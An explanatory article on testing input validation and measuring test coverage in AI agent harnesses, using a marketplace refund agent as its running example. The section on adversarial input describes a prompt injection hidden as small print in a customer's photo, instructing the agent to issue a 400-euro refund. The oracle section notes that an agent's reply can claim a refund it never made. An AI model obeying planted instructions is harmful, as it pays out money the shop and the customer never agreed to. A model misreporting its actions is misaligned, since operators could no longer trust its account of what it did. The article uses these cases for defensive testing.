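# Input validation testing and coverage measurement for AI agents

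## What is input validation testing when part of the system is an AI agent?

Input validation is the step where a program determines how to handle outside data before the rest of the program acts on it. Input validation testing means sending the program broken, odd or hostile data to check that this step handles it correctly and that the program still behaves acceptably when bad data gets past it. Developers of web forms, file readers and payment systems have done this kind of testing for decades.

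An AI agent makes input validation testing harder. In an agent, a language model chooses actions to complete a task, usually calls to tools such as a search function or a payment service. The harness is the ordinary code around the model that passes it context, parses its output, enforces limits and runs the tools. An agent therefore receives input from more sources than a web form does, including the model itself, because the harness has to read the model's text and act on it.

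The usual reference for the failure is MITRE's *CWE-20*, the entry on improper input validation in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The weakness is present when a product "does not validate or incorrectly validates that the input has the properties" needed to process it safely and correctly. Whether an input is valid depends on its use, so a string can be a good surname but useless as an order number. Because the definition covers correctness as well as safety, it also applies to an input that leads a shop to refund the wrong order, even if nothing is stolen.

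Input validation checks properties such as size, syntax, type, consistency between fields, conformance to business rules, and ownership. Practitioners commonly split these checks into syntactic and semantic ones. SAP, the business-software company, classes checks on permitted length, characters, ranges and values as syntactic, and checks on the status of business objects and the dependencies between arguments as semantic. In an example from MITRE, "boat" passes a check for alphanumeric characters but is still wrong where the program expects a colour. As a rule of thumb, a check is syntactic if it needs only the value and a fixed specification (is this a positive number with two decimals?). It is semantic if the code has to consult a database or know who is asking (does this order exist, and may this person have a refund on it?).

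A validator can accept an input, reject it, repair it, or ask the sender what they meant. MITRE recommends listing what is acceptable and rejecting or transforming everything else. Repair is risky because it can change the input's meaning. For example, a routine that deletes commas from numbers turns a European "40,00" into 4000. An agent that is already talking with a customer can ask for clarification more easily than a file parser can.

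Testing the validator is separate from testing how the system handles the inputs the validator accepts. A validator test has a clear expected result. For example, the validator should reject a refund amount of minus 40. The tests should also include valid inputs, since a validator that rejects those is faulty too. Testing how the system handles accepted inputs is a matter of robustness, the ability of a system to keep behaving acceptably on inputs its designers did not plan for. The Australian Government's addendum on agents to its AI technical standard requires agencies to test for robustness against unexpected inputs or scenarios. For a web form with strict fields, a good validator leaves fairly little robustness testing to do. An agent's validator has to accept almost anything a customer might type, so most of the testing has to check what the agent does with accepted inputs.

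### A refund request from start to finish

Suppose an online marketplace runs a refund agent. It reads customer messages, and before any money moves the harness applies four fixed eligibility rules:

- The order belongs to the logged-in customer.
- Delivery took place no more than 30 days ago.
- The item was not a final-sale item.
- The refund, added to any earlier refunds on the order, does not exceed the price paid.

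These rules form a rule-based component because people wrote the conditions explicitly and the same input always gives the same result. If all four hold, the harness calls a payment tool with an order number, an amount and a currency.

A customer writes that the kettle in order 48213 arrived cracked, attaches a photo and asks for a refund. The kettle cost 40 euros and arrived 12 days ago. This request crosses several trust boundaries on its way to a payment. ai.engineer's *AI security* defines a trust boundary as a crossing between components with different identities, permissions, operators or validation assumptions.

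The message makes the first crossing. The photo crosses separately because separate software has to decode it and because any writing in the picture can reach the model. The harness then adds memory, a note from a chat last spring that the customer prefers refunds to the original card. That note came from an earlier customer message and deserves no more trust than that message did. The model then writes a call to the order-lookup tool. That text is now input to the harness, which must check whether the call is usable. The lookup returns an order record, including a comment field that the seller fills in. The agent also retrieves the seller's own page of return instructions, which neither the customer nor the marketplace wrote. Finally, the model writes a second call, for a refund of 40 euros on order 48213, and its arguments pass through the eligibility rules to the payment tool.

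| Input point | Who can shape it | What ordinary code can check | What depends on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| User message | The customer | Length, encoding, login session | What the customer wants, and for which item |
| Attachment | The customer, or whoever made the file | File type, size, whether it decodes | Whether the photo shows a crack |
| Memory | Anyone whose earlier words the agent stored | Whether the record belongs to this customer, its age and size | Whether the note still applies |
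| Tool result | The order service, and the seller through the comment field | Required fields, types, matching order number | How to read the comment |
| Retrieved page | The seller | Web address, size | Which passages bear on the case, and whether to disregard instructions in them |
| Model output entering the harness | The model, and everyone who supplied its context | Whether it parses, whether the named tool exists | Whether this was the right call to make |
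| Tool arguments | The model, and everyone who supplied its context | Type, range, the four eligibility rules | Whether the order and amount match the request |

Other agents would need different rows. The AWS guidance *Secure agent inputs and outputs* counts messages between agents as an input surface, alongside user messages, tool outputs and retrieved content. A refund agent that consulted a separate fraud-checking agent would therefore have an eighth point to test.

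The bottom two rows are easy to forget. According to AWS, a common mistake is to validate user input but not the parameters that the model produces, on the assumption that a model cannot generate malformed output. CWE-1426, a catalogue entry on generative AI output that the security company Mondoo reproduces, starts from the opposite premise that nobody can trust such output, and concludes that the component producing it should run without privileges.

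*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a study of how thoroughly developers test agent harnesses, includes a few lines of Python to illustrate how model output flows through code. For each tool call from the model, the code looks up the tool's name in a table, decodes the arguments from JSON (a text format for structured data) and passes them straight to the tool. The example is not meant as a pattern to copy. A misspelt tool name or a missing bracket raises an error that nothing in the code catches, and the run ends. In a refund agent with the same structure, an amount of 4000 in place of 40 would raise no error.

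### Checks in code and checks by a model

The checks in the third column of the table are deterministic, so they return the same verdict whenever they are given the same data. The fourth column holds judgements that someone or something has to make by reading. A designer can add another model to make these judgements. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, describes both rule-based and AI-based guardrails. Rule-based guardrails include lists of allowed values, schema validation (checking data against a written description of its fields and types) and permission checks. AI-based guardrails include classifiers and language models that review another model's work. An AI-based check can catch a hostile sentence that no pattern would match, but it also needs testing, which involves the same difficulties as testing the model it guards.

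Since November 2025, ATLAS has included a specific entry, AML.M0033, on input and output validation for agent components. In it, MITRE recommends a common data format, schema validation, checks for leaks of sensitive information and the removal of possible injections or unsafe code, all "external to the AI agent". The entry does not define where the agent ends. If the agent includes the harness, even the four eligibility rules are in the wrong place, which seems too strict. The more useful reading is that validation belongs where the model's text cannot alter it. A comparison in code qualifies because it runs whatever the model has written, but an instruction asking the model to respect the 30-day limit does not, because a clever message may lead the model to ignore it.

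A check written in code can still approve the wrong refund, because the values it checks may have come from the model. Suppose the customer bought two kettles in separate orders, one for 40 euros and one for 65, and the model picks the wrong order. That order belongs to the customer, it is recent, it is not final sale, and the refund amount equals the price. All four rules pass, and the shop refunds the wrong kettle. The rules stop ineligible refunds but don't check whether the model understood the message. For the same reason, the harness should take the customer's identity from the login session and not from anything the model writes. Otherwise the ownership rule would be checking one of the model's claims against another.

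The order of the steps also matters. MITRE advises decoding an input into its standard internal form before validating it, then converting it to the expected type, and only then checking ranges and consistency between fields. Data from several sources should be validated after it is combined. For example, a request to refund 30 euros on the 40-euro kettle looks valid by itself, and so does an order record showing an earlier refund of 20 euros, but together the two refunds exceed the price.

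### Why natural language makes testing harder

An old way to validate structured data is to write a formal grammar for the input and build a recognizer, a piece of code that accepts the strings the grammar allows and rejects all others. MITRE lists this among its mitigations. It suits the refund call well, because the order number has five digits, the amount is positive with two decimals, and the currency comes from a short list.

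No such grammar exists for refund requests. "Second kettle in pieces. Well done." may well be a refund request, though it contains no order number and doesn't mention money. Code can still limit a message's length and check its encoding, but it cannot list the acceptable messages and refuse the rest. Free text was already hard to validate before agents. ipsec.pl's *Input validation of free-form Unicode text in Python* quotes a cheat sheet from OWASP, a software security non-profit, that calls free-text fields the most difficult to validate, and the article finds the available guidance on them vague. A blog only has to store and display the text, so the danger lies mostly in characters that a browser might treat as code, and the blog's software can neutralise those. With an agent, the danger can lie in what the text means, and neutralising characters does not remove it.

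The same input can also give different results on different runs. A language model usually produces text by sampling from probabilities over possible next words, and Xiong and colleagues describe the outputs a harness must handle as nondeterministic. The cracked-kettle message might produce a refund call on one run and a request for a clearer photo on the next. The agent's surroundings change too, since the seller can edit the returns page and the memory grows with each conversation. One passing run is therefore enough to settle a test case for an eligibility rule, but for a customer message it shows only one of the possible results.

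A test oracle is whatever decides whether the response to a test input is right. For the 30-day rule, the oracle just subtracts one date from another. The Australian Government describes a general version, ground truth evaluation, in which testers prepare inputs with matching outputs and score the agent's results against them. This works less well when more than one response is reasonable. If a customer writes that a kettle is cracked but still boils and asks what the shop can do, the agent could reasonably offer a partial refund, explain how to return the kettle, or ask which the customer would prefer. A practical oracle for such a case ignores the wording and checks that the agent makes no payment before the customer has agreed to an amount, pays no more than once, and doesn't pay more than the price. It should use the trace, which is the record of a run's inputs, model outputs, tool calls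 and results. The reply to the customer is poor evidence because a model can write that it has issued a refund without having called the payment tool.

### Malformed, unexpected and adversarial input

Malformed input does not match the expected format, type, encoding or range. In the refund agent, the model might write the amount as "forty euros" where the payment tool requires a number. Malformed input is the easiest kind to produce in bulk, as fuzzing tools do, and the easiest to judge, because testers can check it against a specification.

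Unexpected input is well-formed but outside what the designers planned for. For example, a customer might ask for a refund to their own card for a gift that someone else paid for. Every field is valid, but the designers never decided what should happen, so the test may reveal a gap in the policy before it reveals one in the software.

Adversarial input comes from someone who wants the system to fail or to serve another purpose. Such a person might add small print to the edge of the kettle photo, stating that the marketplace has approved a 400-euro refund and that the agent should issue it immediately. If the agent obeys, that is prompt injection, in which an agent reads content containing planted instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. The fourth eligibility rule would block this payment because the kettle cost 40 euros, but an injected request for 40 euros would pass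 all four rules even if nothing was wrong with the kettle.

Adversarial input differs from the other classes in the intent behind it, which the format does not reveal. As ai.engineer points out, an input can be structurally valid and relevant to the task and still be adversarial. An attacker can also use a malformed file. An attack may take more than one message, so OWASP's *Input threats* lists rate limits and controls on series of inputs as well as the handling of single anomalous inputs.

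Tests should distinguish unexpected inputs from adversarial ones because an agent should respond to them differently. The Australian Government blurs the distinction somewhat by referring to unexpected inputs in its criterion and adversarial situations in its description of robustness testing. MITRE's advice to assume that all input is malicious is sound for code that parses bytes, but an agent that followed it would serve customers very badly. If a test suite contained only attacks, an agent could score well by refusing everyone with an unusual problem.

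### Coverage and mutation score

Coverage is the share of test obligations that the tests meet. Each obligation is one thing the tests should exercise, and the full list of obligations is the denominator. Xiong and colleagues use two common lists, the lines of the code and its branches, a branch being one outcome of a decision. The 30-day rule has two branches. A suite whose only order arrived 12 days ago covers one of them, and adding an order from 45 days ago covers the other. The list can also hold combinations of input values, as in t-way coverage, or three classes of input at each of the seven input points, which makes 21 obligations. A team that tests all three classes but only in customer messages meets three of the 21, about 14 percent, even if those messages exercise every branch of the eligibility rules.

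Coverage measures which code ran, so a test that checks nothing can produce the same coverage as a careful one. Mutation testing measures whether tests detect faults. A tool inserts small errors into copies of the program, called mutants, and the mutation score is the proportion of mutants that the tests detect. Xiong and colleagues count a mutant as killed when a test passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. Suppose the tool changes "no more than 30 days" to "fewer than 30 days". The tests at 12 and 45 days give the same results on both versions, so the mutant survives despite full branch coverage, and only a test at exactly 30 days kills it. The method assumes that the inserted error caused the test to fail. With a live model, a test may fail on the unaltered program in one run out of ten, so it is more reliable to give the harness fixed model outputs and mutate the code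 that handles them.

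## How are rule-based components tested against bad input?

The 30-day rule is a single comparison, so a few well-chosen dates test it thoroughly. Refund policies usually combine several conditions. Suppose the marketplace replaces the 30-day rule with a broader one and leaves the ownership, final-sale and price rules as they were. The harness now allows a refund if the order is at most 30 days old (counting from delivery) or the item is faulty, the marketplace has not already refunded the order in full, and the amount is within a limit of 100 euros. In short form:

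(recent OR faulty) AND not yet refunded AND within limit

A tester can call this rule directly with made-up field values, without running a model or connecting to a payment service, so each test takes a fraction of a second.

### Choosing values for each field

An equivalence class is a set of values that the program should treat alike, so one value can stand for the others.

| Field | Valid classes | Invalid classes |
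|---|---|---|
| Age in days | 0 to 30; 31 or more | Missing; negative; text such as "last Tuesday"; not-a-number |
| Faulty | True; false | Missing; the text "false"; a number |
| Already refunded | True; false | Missing; the text "no"; a number |
| Amount in euros | 0.01 to 100.00; above 100.00 | Missing; 0 or less; text such as "forty"; not-a-number; more than two decimals |

The rule should return a verdict for a valid input, such as an age of 45 days. If the input is invalid, such as an age of minus 3, the harness should report an error before the rule runs. Each test should contain only one invalid value, because a harness that stops at the first error never reaches the second.

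Some invalid classes that seem minor can cost money. In Python, any non-empty text counts as true, so a careless harness would take the text "false" to mean that an item is faulty and waive the 30-day limit. Not-a-number is a value computers use for undefined arithmetic, and every "greater than" or "less than" comparison with it is false. Code that refuses amounts above 100 therefore accepts it, while code that accepts only amounts up to 100 rejects it, even though both treat every ordinary number the same way.

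Code that fills in missing values is dangerous. In *Spec-Driven PBT*, Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested 25 applications built by coding agents. In one of them, an online shop, they found a route that turned an empty quantity into 1 and added the item to the cart. A refund harness that did the same might replace a missing order age with 0 days, so every undated order would count as recent.

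Boundary values are the values on either side of a point where the result should change. For the amount, the harness should reject 0 euros as invalid, and the rule should allow 0.01 and 100.00 euros but refuse 100.01. For the age, the boundary values are 30 and 31 days, and the item in those tests must not be faulty, since a fault makes the age irrelevant. Guo, Li and Tsuchiya (2025) note in *Boundary Value Test Input Generation Using Prompt Engineering with LLMs* that equivalence classes alone can overlook edge cases, and that boundary values are particularly suited to finding off-by-one errors. Testing boundaries can also expose gaps in the policy. For example, if the code subtracts timestamps instead of calendar dates, somebody has to decide what happens at 30 days and one hour.

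A boundary can depend on more than one field. For example, if 20 euros have already been refunded on a 40-euro kettle, the price rule puts the boundary between 20.00 and 20.01 euros. Guo and colleagues asked language models to propose boundary inputs for eight C and C++ programs. The models did well on common boundary faults but struggled with complex or less common inputs. When a limit is already written down, simple arithmetic finds boundary values more reliably.

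### Sixteen combinations or five tests

Each of the rule's four conditions can be true or false, which gives 16 combinations. A decision table lists the required result for each combination.

| | Not refunded, within limit | Not refunded, over limit | Refunded, within limit | Refunded, over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent, faulty | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Recent, not faulty | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
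| Older, faulty | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Older, not faulty | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) asks for fewer tests. It requires the tests to show that each condition can change the result on its own. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain it for aviation, where the most safety-critical class of airborne software must meet it. A decision with n independent conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests, so the refund rule needs five:

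| Test | Age | Faulty | Refunded | Amount | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 days | No | No | 40 | Allow | Starting point |
| 2 | 45 days | No | No | 40 | Refuse | Against test 1, only the age condition changed |
| 3 | 45 days | Yes | No | 40 | Allow | Against test 2, only the faulty condition changed |
| 4 | 12 days | No | Yes | 40 | Refuse | Against test 1, only the refund status changed |
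| 5 | 12 days | No | No | 140 | Refuse | Against test 1, only the limit condition changed |

Tests can satisfy a weaker coverage measure and still miss errors. For example, two tests, one with all four conditions true and one with all four false, would cover both values of every condition and both results. They would still pass if a developer had typed AND instead of OR between "recent" and "faulty". Test 1 catches that error because it checks that a recent item with no fault gets a refund.

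The five tests leave out eleven combinations, including the most ordinary claim, a recent order with a faulty item. If a developer had written the first part as "recent or faulty, but not both", all five tests would pass and MC/DC would be complete, but the harness would refuse the customer whose kettle arrived cracked 12 days ago. Testing the full decision table catches this mistake.

For a rule this small, it is better to run all 16 combinations. This is consistent with NASA's software handbook, which recommends MC/DC when testing the full table is impractical. Hayhurst and colleagues report avionics code containing decisions with 36 or more conditions. At 100 tests a second, testing every combination of 36 independent conditions would take nearly 22 years, while MC/DC could require as few as 37 tests. Testing combinations of many input factors beyond a single rule requires a different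 kind of coverage target.

### Faults that MC/DC misses

MC/DC requires no tests for a rule that the developer forgot to implement. If the policy excludes gift cards but the code has no gift-card condition, tests can still reach 100 percent MC/DC. Hayhurst and colleagues therefore insist on deriving tests from the requirements and then measuring how much of the code those tests exercise. Tests derived from the code cannot reveal a requirement that the code ignores, and the people who write them tend to accept whatever the code does as the expected result.

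Tests can also miss a wrong limit. If a developer types 120 instead of the policy's 100, the tests at 40 and 140 euros still pass. *Teralizer* (2025), a paper on turning ordinary unit tests into tests with many inputs, gives a similar example. A test that the absolute value of 0 is 0 still passes after someone changes the condition "x is at least 0" to "x equals 0", because 0 satisfies both. A test with any positive number would fail.

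The same five MC/DC tests for the refund rule can use 30 and 31 days instead of 12 and 45, and 100.00 and 100.01 euros instead of 40 and 140. They still satisfy MC/DC, and they now catch a limit wrongly coded as 120 euros, provided the tester took the figure of 100 from the policy and not from the code.

Direct tests of the rule also miss any value that never reaches it. The harness might compare 95 with a limit of 100 euros without checking the currency, then ask the payment tool for 95 pounds, which is more than 100 euros. Shukla and colleagues found a fault of this kind in an events application. The registration form checked the username as the member typed it, but the application changed some Unicode characters before storing it. As a result, the member could not log in, and the check for duplicate usernames had compared the wrong text. To find such faults, a tester has to send requests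 through the whole harness and compare the values the rule checked with the arguments that reach a stand-in payment tool. This comparison does not measure how much of the surrounding harness code the tests exercise.

### Checking the rules without running them

Some mistakes are visible in the rules themselves. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, surveyed programs that look for such mistakes in expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules that human specialists supply. The same checks suit a refund policy that a marketplace stores as a list of rules:

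- Contradictory rules give incompatible results for the same input. If one rule allows refunds on faulty items and another refuses them on final-sale items, a faulty final-sale kettle gets both verdicts.
- Unreachable rules have conditions that no permitted input can meet. An offer of store credit for orders over 30 days old can never apply if the developer put it in a branch that handles only recent orders.
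- Missing rules leave some permitted input without a verdict. If one rule covers orders under 30 days old and another covers orders over 30 days old, an order at exactly 30 days falls between them.

These checks need some human help. A program can detect that "allow" and "do not allow" conflict, but an expert has to declare that, say, an item cannot be both "final sale" and "returnable". A finding may also be harmless, and Preece and colleagues treat each one as a symptom that the designer has to investigate. For example, a rule allowing refunds on faulty items under 50 euros is redundant if another allows refunds on all faulty items, but the broader rule may be missing a condition its author intended.

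Standards bodies now include this kind of checking in AI testing. ISO/IEC's technical specification *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) defines static testing as examining an item against quality or other criteria without executing it, such as by review or static analysis. Along with clauses on testing data and models, it has a separate clause on static testing of knowledge engineering systems, which it describes as having a knowledge base that combines knowledge of contents with knowledge of methods. It also counts the rules that an expert system captures from human experts as a form of AI model. It is debatable whether a short refund policy is an expert system, but the definition gives testers a good reason to test more than the language model.

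### Testing a property with generated inputs

Each test so far has a known right answer. Property-based testing instead checks a property, a general statement that should hold for every permitted input. A program generates inputs and looks for one that violates the property. For the refund agent, one property is that total refunds on an order never exceed the price paid.

To test that total refunds never exceed the price, a generator draws a price and a series of refund requests. The harness processes the requests with a stand-in payment tool, and the test adds up the payments after each request. Suppose the code compares each new refund with the price but ignores the earlier ones. The test might first fail with a price of 83.17 euros and six requests. Hypothesis, a Python library for this kind of testing, then shrinks the failing input by searching for the simplest one that causes the same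 failure (*Hypothesis-awkward*, 2026). Here that could be a price of 0.02 euros with refunds of 0.01 and then 0.02, which a developer can check by hand.

One property is rarely enough. A harness that refuses every request never exceeds the price, so the tests also need a property that the harness pays every refund the policy allows. Negative amounts can also hide an overpayment, since a refund of minus 40 followed by one of 80 adds up to only 40. Another property should therefore require every payment to be positive.

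Simultaneous requests can also cause errors. Shukla and colleagues had two to five users save changes to the same branch of a code-hosting application at once, and with only two users the application confirmed a change and then lost it. Two simultaneous refund requests could cause a similar problem. If the harness checks both before it records either payment, the rule could correctly approve each one based on the data it had, and the customer would be refunded twice.

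Even a small number of generated inputs can be useful. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) found that 76 percent of the inserted faults that property-based tests detected were found within the first 20 inputs. The rest took more inputs, and a refund rule runs so quickly that there is little reason to stop at 20.

Finding good properties is harder, and developers now give some of this work to AI agents. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent write and run property-based tests for 100 Python packages. The agent produced 984 bug reports. The researchers sampled 50 of the better-scoring reports and found that 56 percent described real bugs. A person therefore still has to decide whether a failed test reveals a bug or checks for a property the program was never meant to have.

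The source of the properties affects which bugs the tests find. Shukla and colleagues compared an agent that began with the product requirements with one that saw only the code. Of 169 distinct candidate bugs, both agents found 70, the requirements-first agent alone found 56, and the code-only agent alone found 43. Input-handling faults made up 49 percent of the bugs that only the code-only agent found, against 16 percent for the requirements-first agent. The exact counts may be somewhat off because a language model judged which bugs were real, though people agreed with it on all 25 cases they checked.

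The code and the policy are both useful for testing a refund agent. The code shows where the agent converts text to numbers without a check, but only the policy shows that the limit should be 100. In a chat application, the code-based agent noticed that two copies of a permission rule disagreed, but it proposed changing the correct copy.

### When a model fills in the fields

The order's age and refund status come from the marketplace's records. The amount and the "faulty" field are less certain because the model derives them from the customer's message and photo. Suppose a customer writes, 45 days after delivery, that the kettle boils well but is louder than expected, and the model marks it as faulty. The rule then allows the refund, as it should for a faulty item. All 16 tests of the decision table would still pass because the error is in the value the model supplied, not in the rule.

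Testers therefore need a separate set of messages for which people have agreed on the right field values, so they can check the model's values against these one field at a time. They should run each message more than once. The set should also include messages that don't mention the item's condition. If the field permits only true or false, the model has to guess. A third value, "unknown", would let the harness ask the customer, but the rule would then need a test to confirm that it doesn't treat "unknown" as true.

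The MC/DC tests help choose the messages. Tests 2 and 3 show that the "faulty" field decides the result when the order is over 30 days old, not yet refunded and within the limit. On a 12-day-old order, a mistake in that field does not change the result. The most useful messages are therefore complaints about older orders, especially complaints that describe disappointment, ordinary wear or damage the customer caused. Mistakes in the amount matter on recent orders too, because the limit and the price rule stop only amounts above their ceilings.

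Property-based tests can replace the model's output with arbitrary values, covering anything the model might write. Refunds should never exceed the price in any of these tests, because the price and the earlier refunds come from the marketplace's own records. The tests can't establish that late refunds go only to faulty items, because the harness has no independent record of whether the kettle works.

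## How well is the code that handles a model's output tested?

The harness has to turn the model's text into a tool call before the refund rule can run. If that step fails, the rule never runs, even if it passes every test in its decision table. The model may leave out a field, name a tool that doesn't exist or write nothing, so the harness has to handle any output.

Xiong and colleagues call the code that handles a model's output LLM-dependent harness code. It includes any statement whose data comes from the output of a model call, or that runs only if that output meets some condition, whether directly or through other statements. In the refund agent, the line that converts the amount to a number has a data dependency on the model. A line that sends a standard request for a photo only when the model makes no tool call has a control dependency, even though it uses none of the model's words.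 The price rule is also dependent code because it checks an amount that comes from the model, but the code that opens the database connection is not.

### Parsing and dispatching a tool call

A bare version of the central routine looks like this in Python:

```python
def run_tool_calls(reply, session):
    results = []
    for call in reply.tool_calls or []:
        tool = TOOLS[call.name]
        args = json.loads(call.arguments)
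        results.append(tool(session, **args))
    return results
```

The routine checks nothing before it runs a tool, so it works only as long as the model writes a correct call.

| Model output | What happens | What a test should require |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name "issue_refund" when the only such tool is "refund" | The lookup raises an error and the run ends | No payment, and an error message the model can act on |
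| Arguments with the closing bracket missing | Decoding raises an error and the run ends | No payment, and a chance for the model to rewrite the call |
| No currency | Python raises an error, unless the refund function has a default currency and pays in that | No payment |
| Amount as the text "10" | Python raises an error on comparing it with a number; JavaScript joins an earlier refund of 20 and "10" into "2010", so the price rule refuses a valid refund | Rejection or conversion before the rules run |
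| No tool call | The loop does nothing and the routine returns an empty list | No record of a refund, whatever the model's message claims |

An error halfway through a reply can do more damage. Suppose the model asks for a 15-euro partial refund on the kettle and then misspells the name of the email tool. The refund goes through, the second call raises an error, and the list of results is lost. If the harness restarts the turn, the model has no record of the payment and may request it again. The price rule allows the second payment because two 15-euro refunds total less than 40 euros. To catch this, a test must include a reply with one good call and one bad one, and count the payments after the restart.

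Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, read 3,037 actively discussed issues from two coding agents, Codex and Gemini-CLI, and two agent frameworks, LangChain and CrewAI. They identified 255 bugs that appear only when the model responds in a particular way and the harness mishandles the response. In 62 of them, the model called a real tool with arguments the harness could not handle. In 49, the reply did not match the format the parser expected. Another 12 came from empty replies and 11 from wrong tool or argument names.

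Bad arguments had different effects in different harnesses. Of LangChain's 12 bugs of this kind, 11 were crashes, because its code often passes Python errors on without handling them. Gemini-CLI often returns the error to the model for another attempt, and 13 of its 29 bugs were retry loops. In one, the model kept trying to replace text that did not exist in the file. Returning errors to the model is still a sensible design, but it needs a limit on attempts and a test of that limit.

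Some of the arguments looked valid. In one Gemini-CLI bug, the model wrote a commit message containing backticks, and the harness passed it to a shell. The shell treated the text between the backticks as a command and dropped it from the message. A type check would have accepted that string, so a test has to check the value the tool finally receives.

### What a schema can and cannot enforce

Many developers now prevent malformed calls with constrained decoding, in which the model's provider turns a schema into a grammar and, at each step of generation, blocks any token (a word or piece of a word) that would break it. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all work this way. For the refund call, a schema could require an order number, a numeric amount and a currency from a short list.

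Constrained decoding works well for preventing malformed output. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), five small models produced valid output 78.6 to 92.9 percent of the time without it and 100 percent of the time with it. It did not fix replies that left out a call the instructions asked for.

Some checks have to wait until the model has finished writing. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) gives the example of checks that fields agree with each other, which developers can write in Pydantic, a Python validation library, but not in JSON Schema. If a refund covers three items, the harness has to add up the three amounts and compare the sum with the total. The same paper reports that models often wrap JSON in Markdown formatting, and that only 48 percent of the outputs that failed for this reason were valid once the researchers removed the wrapping.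 A harness that strips the wrapping therefore has to validate what is left.

A valid call can also be wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models. Every model's output passed the JSON check more than 84 percent of the time, but no model got more than 80.4 percent of the values right. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) added schema enforcement to models that already wrote well-formed tool calls, and the share of correct calls did not change.

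Enforcement can make small models answer less accurately. In *The Constraint Tax* (2026), it raised validity from 61.5 to 100 percent, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7 to 11 percent and well-formed wrong answers rose from 49.5 to 88.9 percent of outputs. For a payment tool, this is a worse result, because the parser stops malformed calls but lets well-formed wrong ones through towards the payment. Larger models seem to be affected less. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, enforcement changed the accuracy of three commercial models' values by between minus 0.7 and plus 3.3 percentage points.

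Tests for malformed calls are still needed once schema enforcement is on, because providers support only part of JSON Schema, a reply can hit its length limit in the middle of an object, and the team may later switch to a model without the feature. GPT-5.4, one of the three commercial models, passed the JSON check 80.8 percent of the time with enforcement and 86.9 percent without it.

### Coverage in ten open-source agents

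To find out how much of this code developers test, Xiong and colleagues chose ten open-source agents, each with at least 10,000 stars on GitHub, a recent release and a test suite they could run. They built a program that marks every call to a model as a source and follows the output through assignments, data fields, function arguments and return values until it finds no more dependent statements. The tracing covers explicit links in the code, so it might miss a note that the agent saves to a file and reads back later.

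They then ran each project's own tests and measured coverage and mutation scores for the dependent code alone:

| Agent | Lines covered | Branches covered | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RD-Agent | 5.39% | 6.73% | 3.58% |
| GPT Researcher | 10.67% | 11.49% | 4.47% |
| PR-Agent | 27.09% | 25.76% | 16.91% |
| Browser Use | 28.30% | 25.48% | 25.23% |
| SWE-agent | 44.81% | 44.15% | 24.11% |
| Aider | 53.87% | 48.93% | 35.10% |
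| OpenHands | 54.91% | 53.42% | 41.66% |
| OpenClaw | 56.73% | 50.55% | 53.18% |
| Roo Code | 68.14% | 62.18% | 60.86% |
| Kimi Code | 92.83% | 83.09% | 70.94% |
| **Average** | **44.27%** | **41.18%** | **33.60%** |

The agents vary widely, and the average gives SWE-agent, with about 13,000 lines of code, the same weight as OpenClaw, with 851,000. Still, in eight of the ten agents, the tests ran less than 60 percent of the dependent lines. About 38 percent of the mutants were in code that no test ran. Another 26 percent were in code that tests ran, but the tests still passed.

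The figures from Xiong and colleagues only partly support their description of dependent code as neglected. Dependent code has lower line coverage than the whole project in eight of the ten agents, but its average branch coverage is slightly higher, at 41.18 percent against 36.84 percent. Developers seem to test these projects thinly throughout. Thin testing matters more in dependent code because it contains more decisions for its size, with 22 percent of the lines but 32 percent of the branches.

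The researchers also sampled 700 branch conditions from the dependent code and sorted them by purpose. Tests exercised every outcome of 25.57 percent of the conditions, only some outcomes of 24.57 percent, and none of 49.86 percent. They fully covered 38 percent of the conditions that handle tool actions, the highest share for any purpose, compared with 18 percent for error recovery and 14 percent for orchestration, the code that decides what the agent does next.

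Their likely explanation is that tool calls have schemas, so a developer can see which variations to try. Orchestration and error recovery depend on what has already happened in the run. For example, the refund agent has a condition that determines what happens when the payment service times out. A test reaches it only after the model has looked up the order and requested the refund, and the payment service has failed to answer. The test then has to cover both the case where the money moved before the timeout and the case where it did not.

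Other studies of agent repositories also show that developers favor testing the parts that are easy to specify. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) classified samples of tests from 39 Python frameworks and 439 Python applications. Tools and workflows accounted for more than 70 percent of the testing effort, the model-driven planning component for less than 5 percent and prompts for about 1 percent. About 23 percent of the application tests were negative tests, which check how code handles errors and invalid input, compared with 8 percent in earlier research on conventional software.

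Hasan and colleagues counted tests by subject and did not measure how much code they ran. Both results can hold, because tools can receive most of the tests while most tool-handling conditions remain only partly covered. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, found conventional tests in 137 of 157 open-source agent projects, but the presence of tests is even weaker evidence of coverage. RD-Agent has 75 tests, and they run about one in twenty of its dependent lines.

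All three studies covered only public projects that met some minimum level of popularity or activity. A company's private refund agent could be better or worse tested.

### Scripting the model's replies

Developers usually test this code with a test double, a stand-in for a real component, that returns a reply written in advance instead of calling a live model. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) combines such replies with traces and automatic checks on them, so that a test runs the same way every time. However, the test no longer involves the model's choices. If the prewritten reply requests a refund for the right kettle, the test cannot show how often the live model would pick the wrong one, even with 100 percent coverage of the dependent code.

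All ten agents in the study by Xiong and colleagues use test doubles extensively, so the use of doubles alone doesn't explain why coverage varies. The researchers compared Kimi Code with OpenClaw and concluded that the quality of the doubles matters. The components of a harness rely on what the researchers call contracts, which are agreements about the data they exchange and the order of events. For example, each tool result has to match the call that produced it. A contract-faithful double follows these agreements, so the test can get past the parser to the code behind it.

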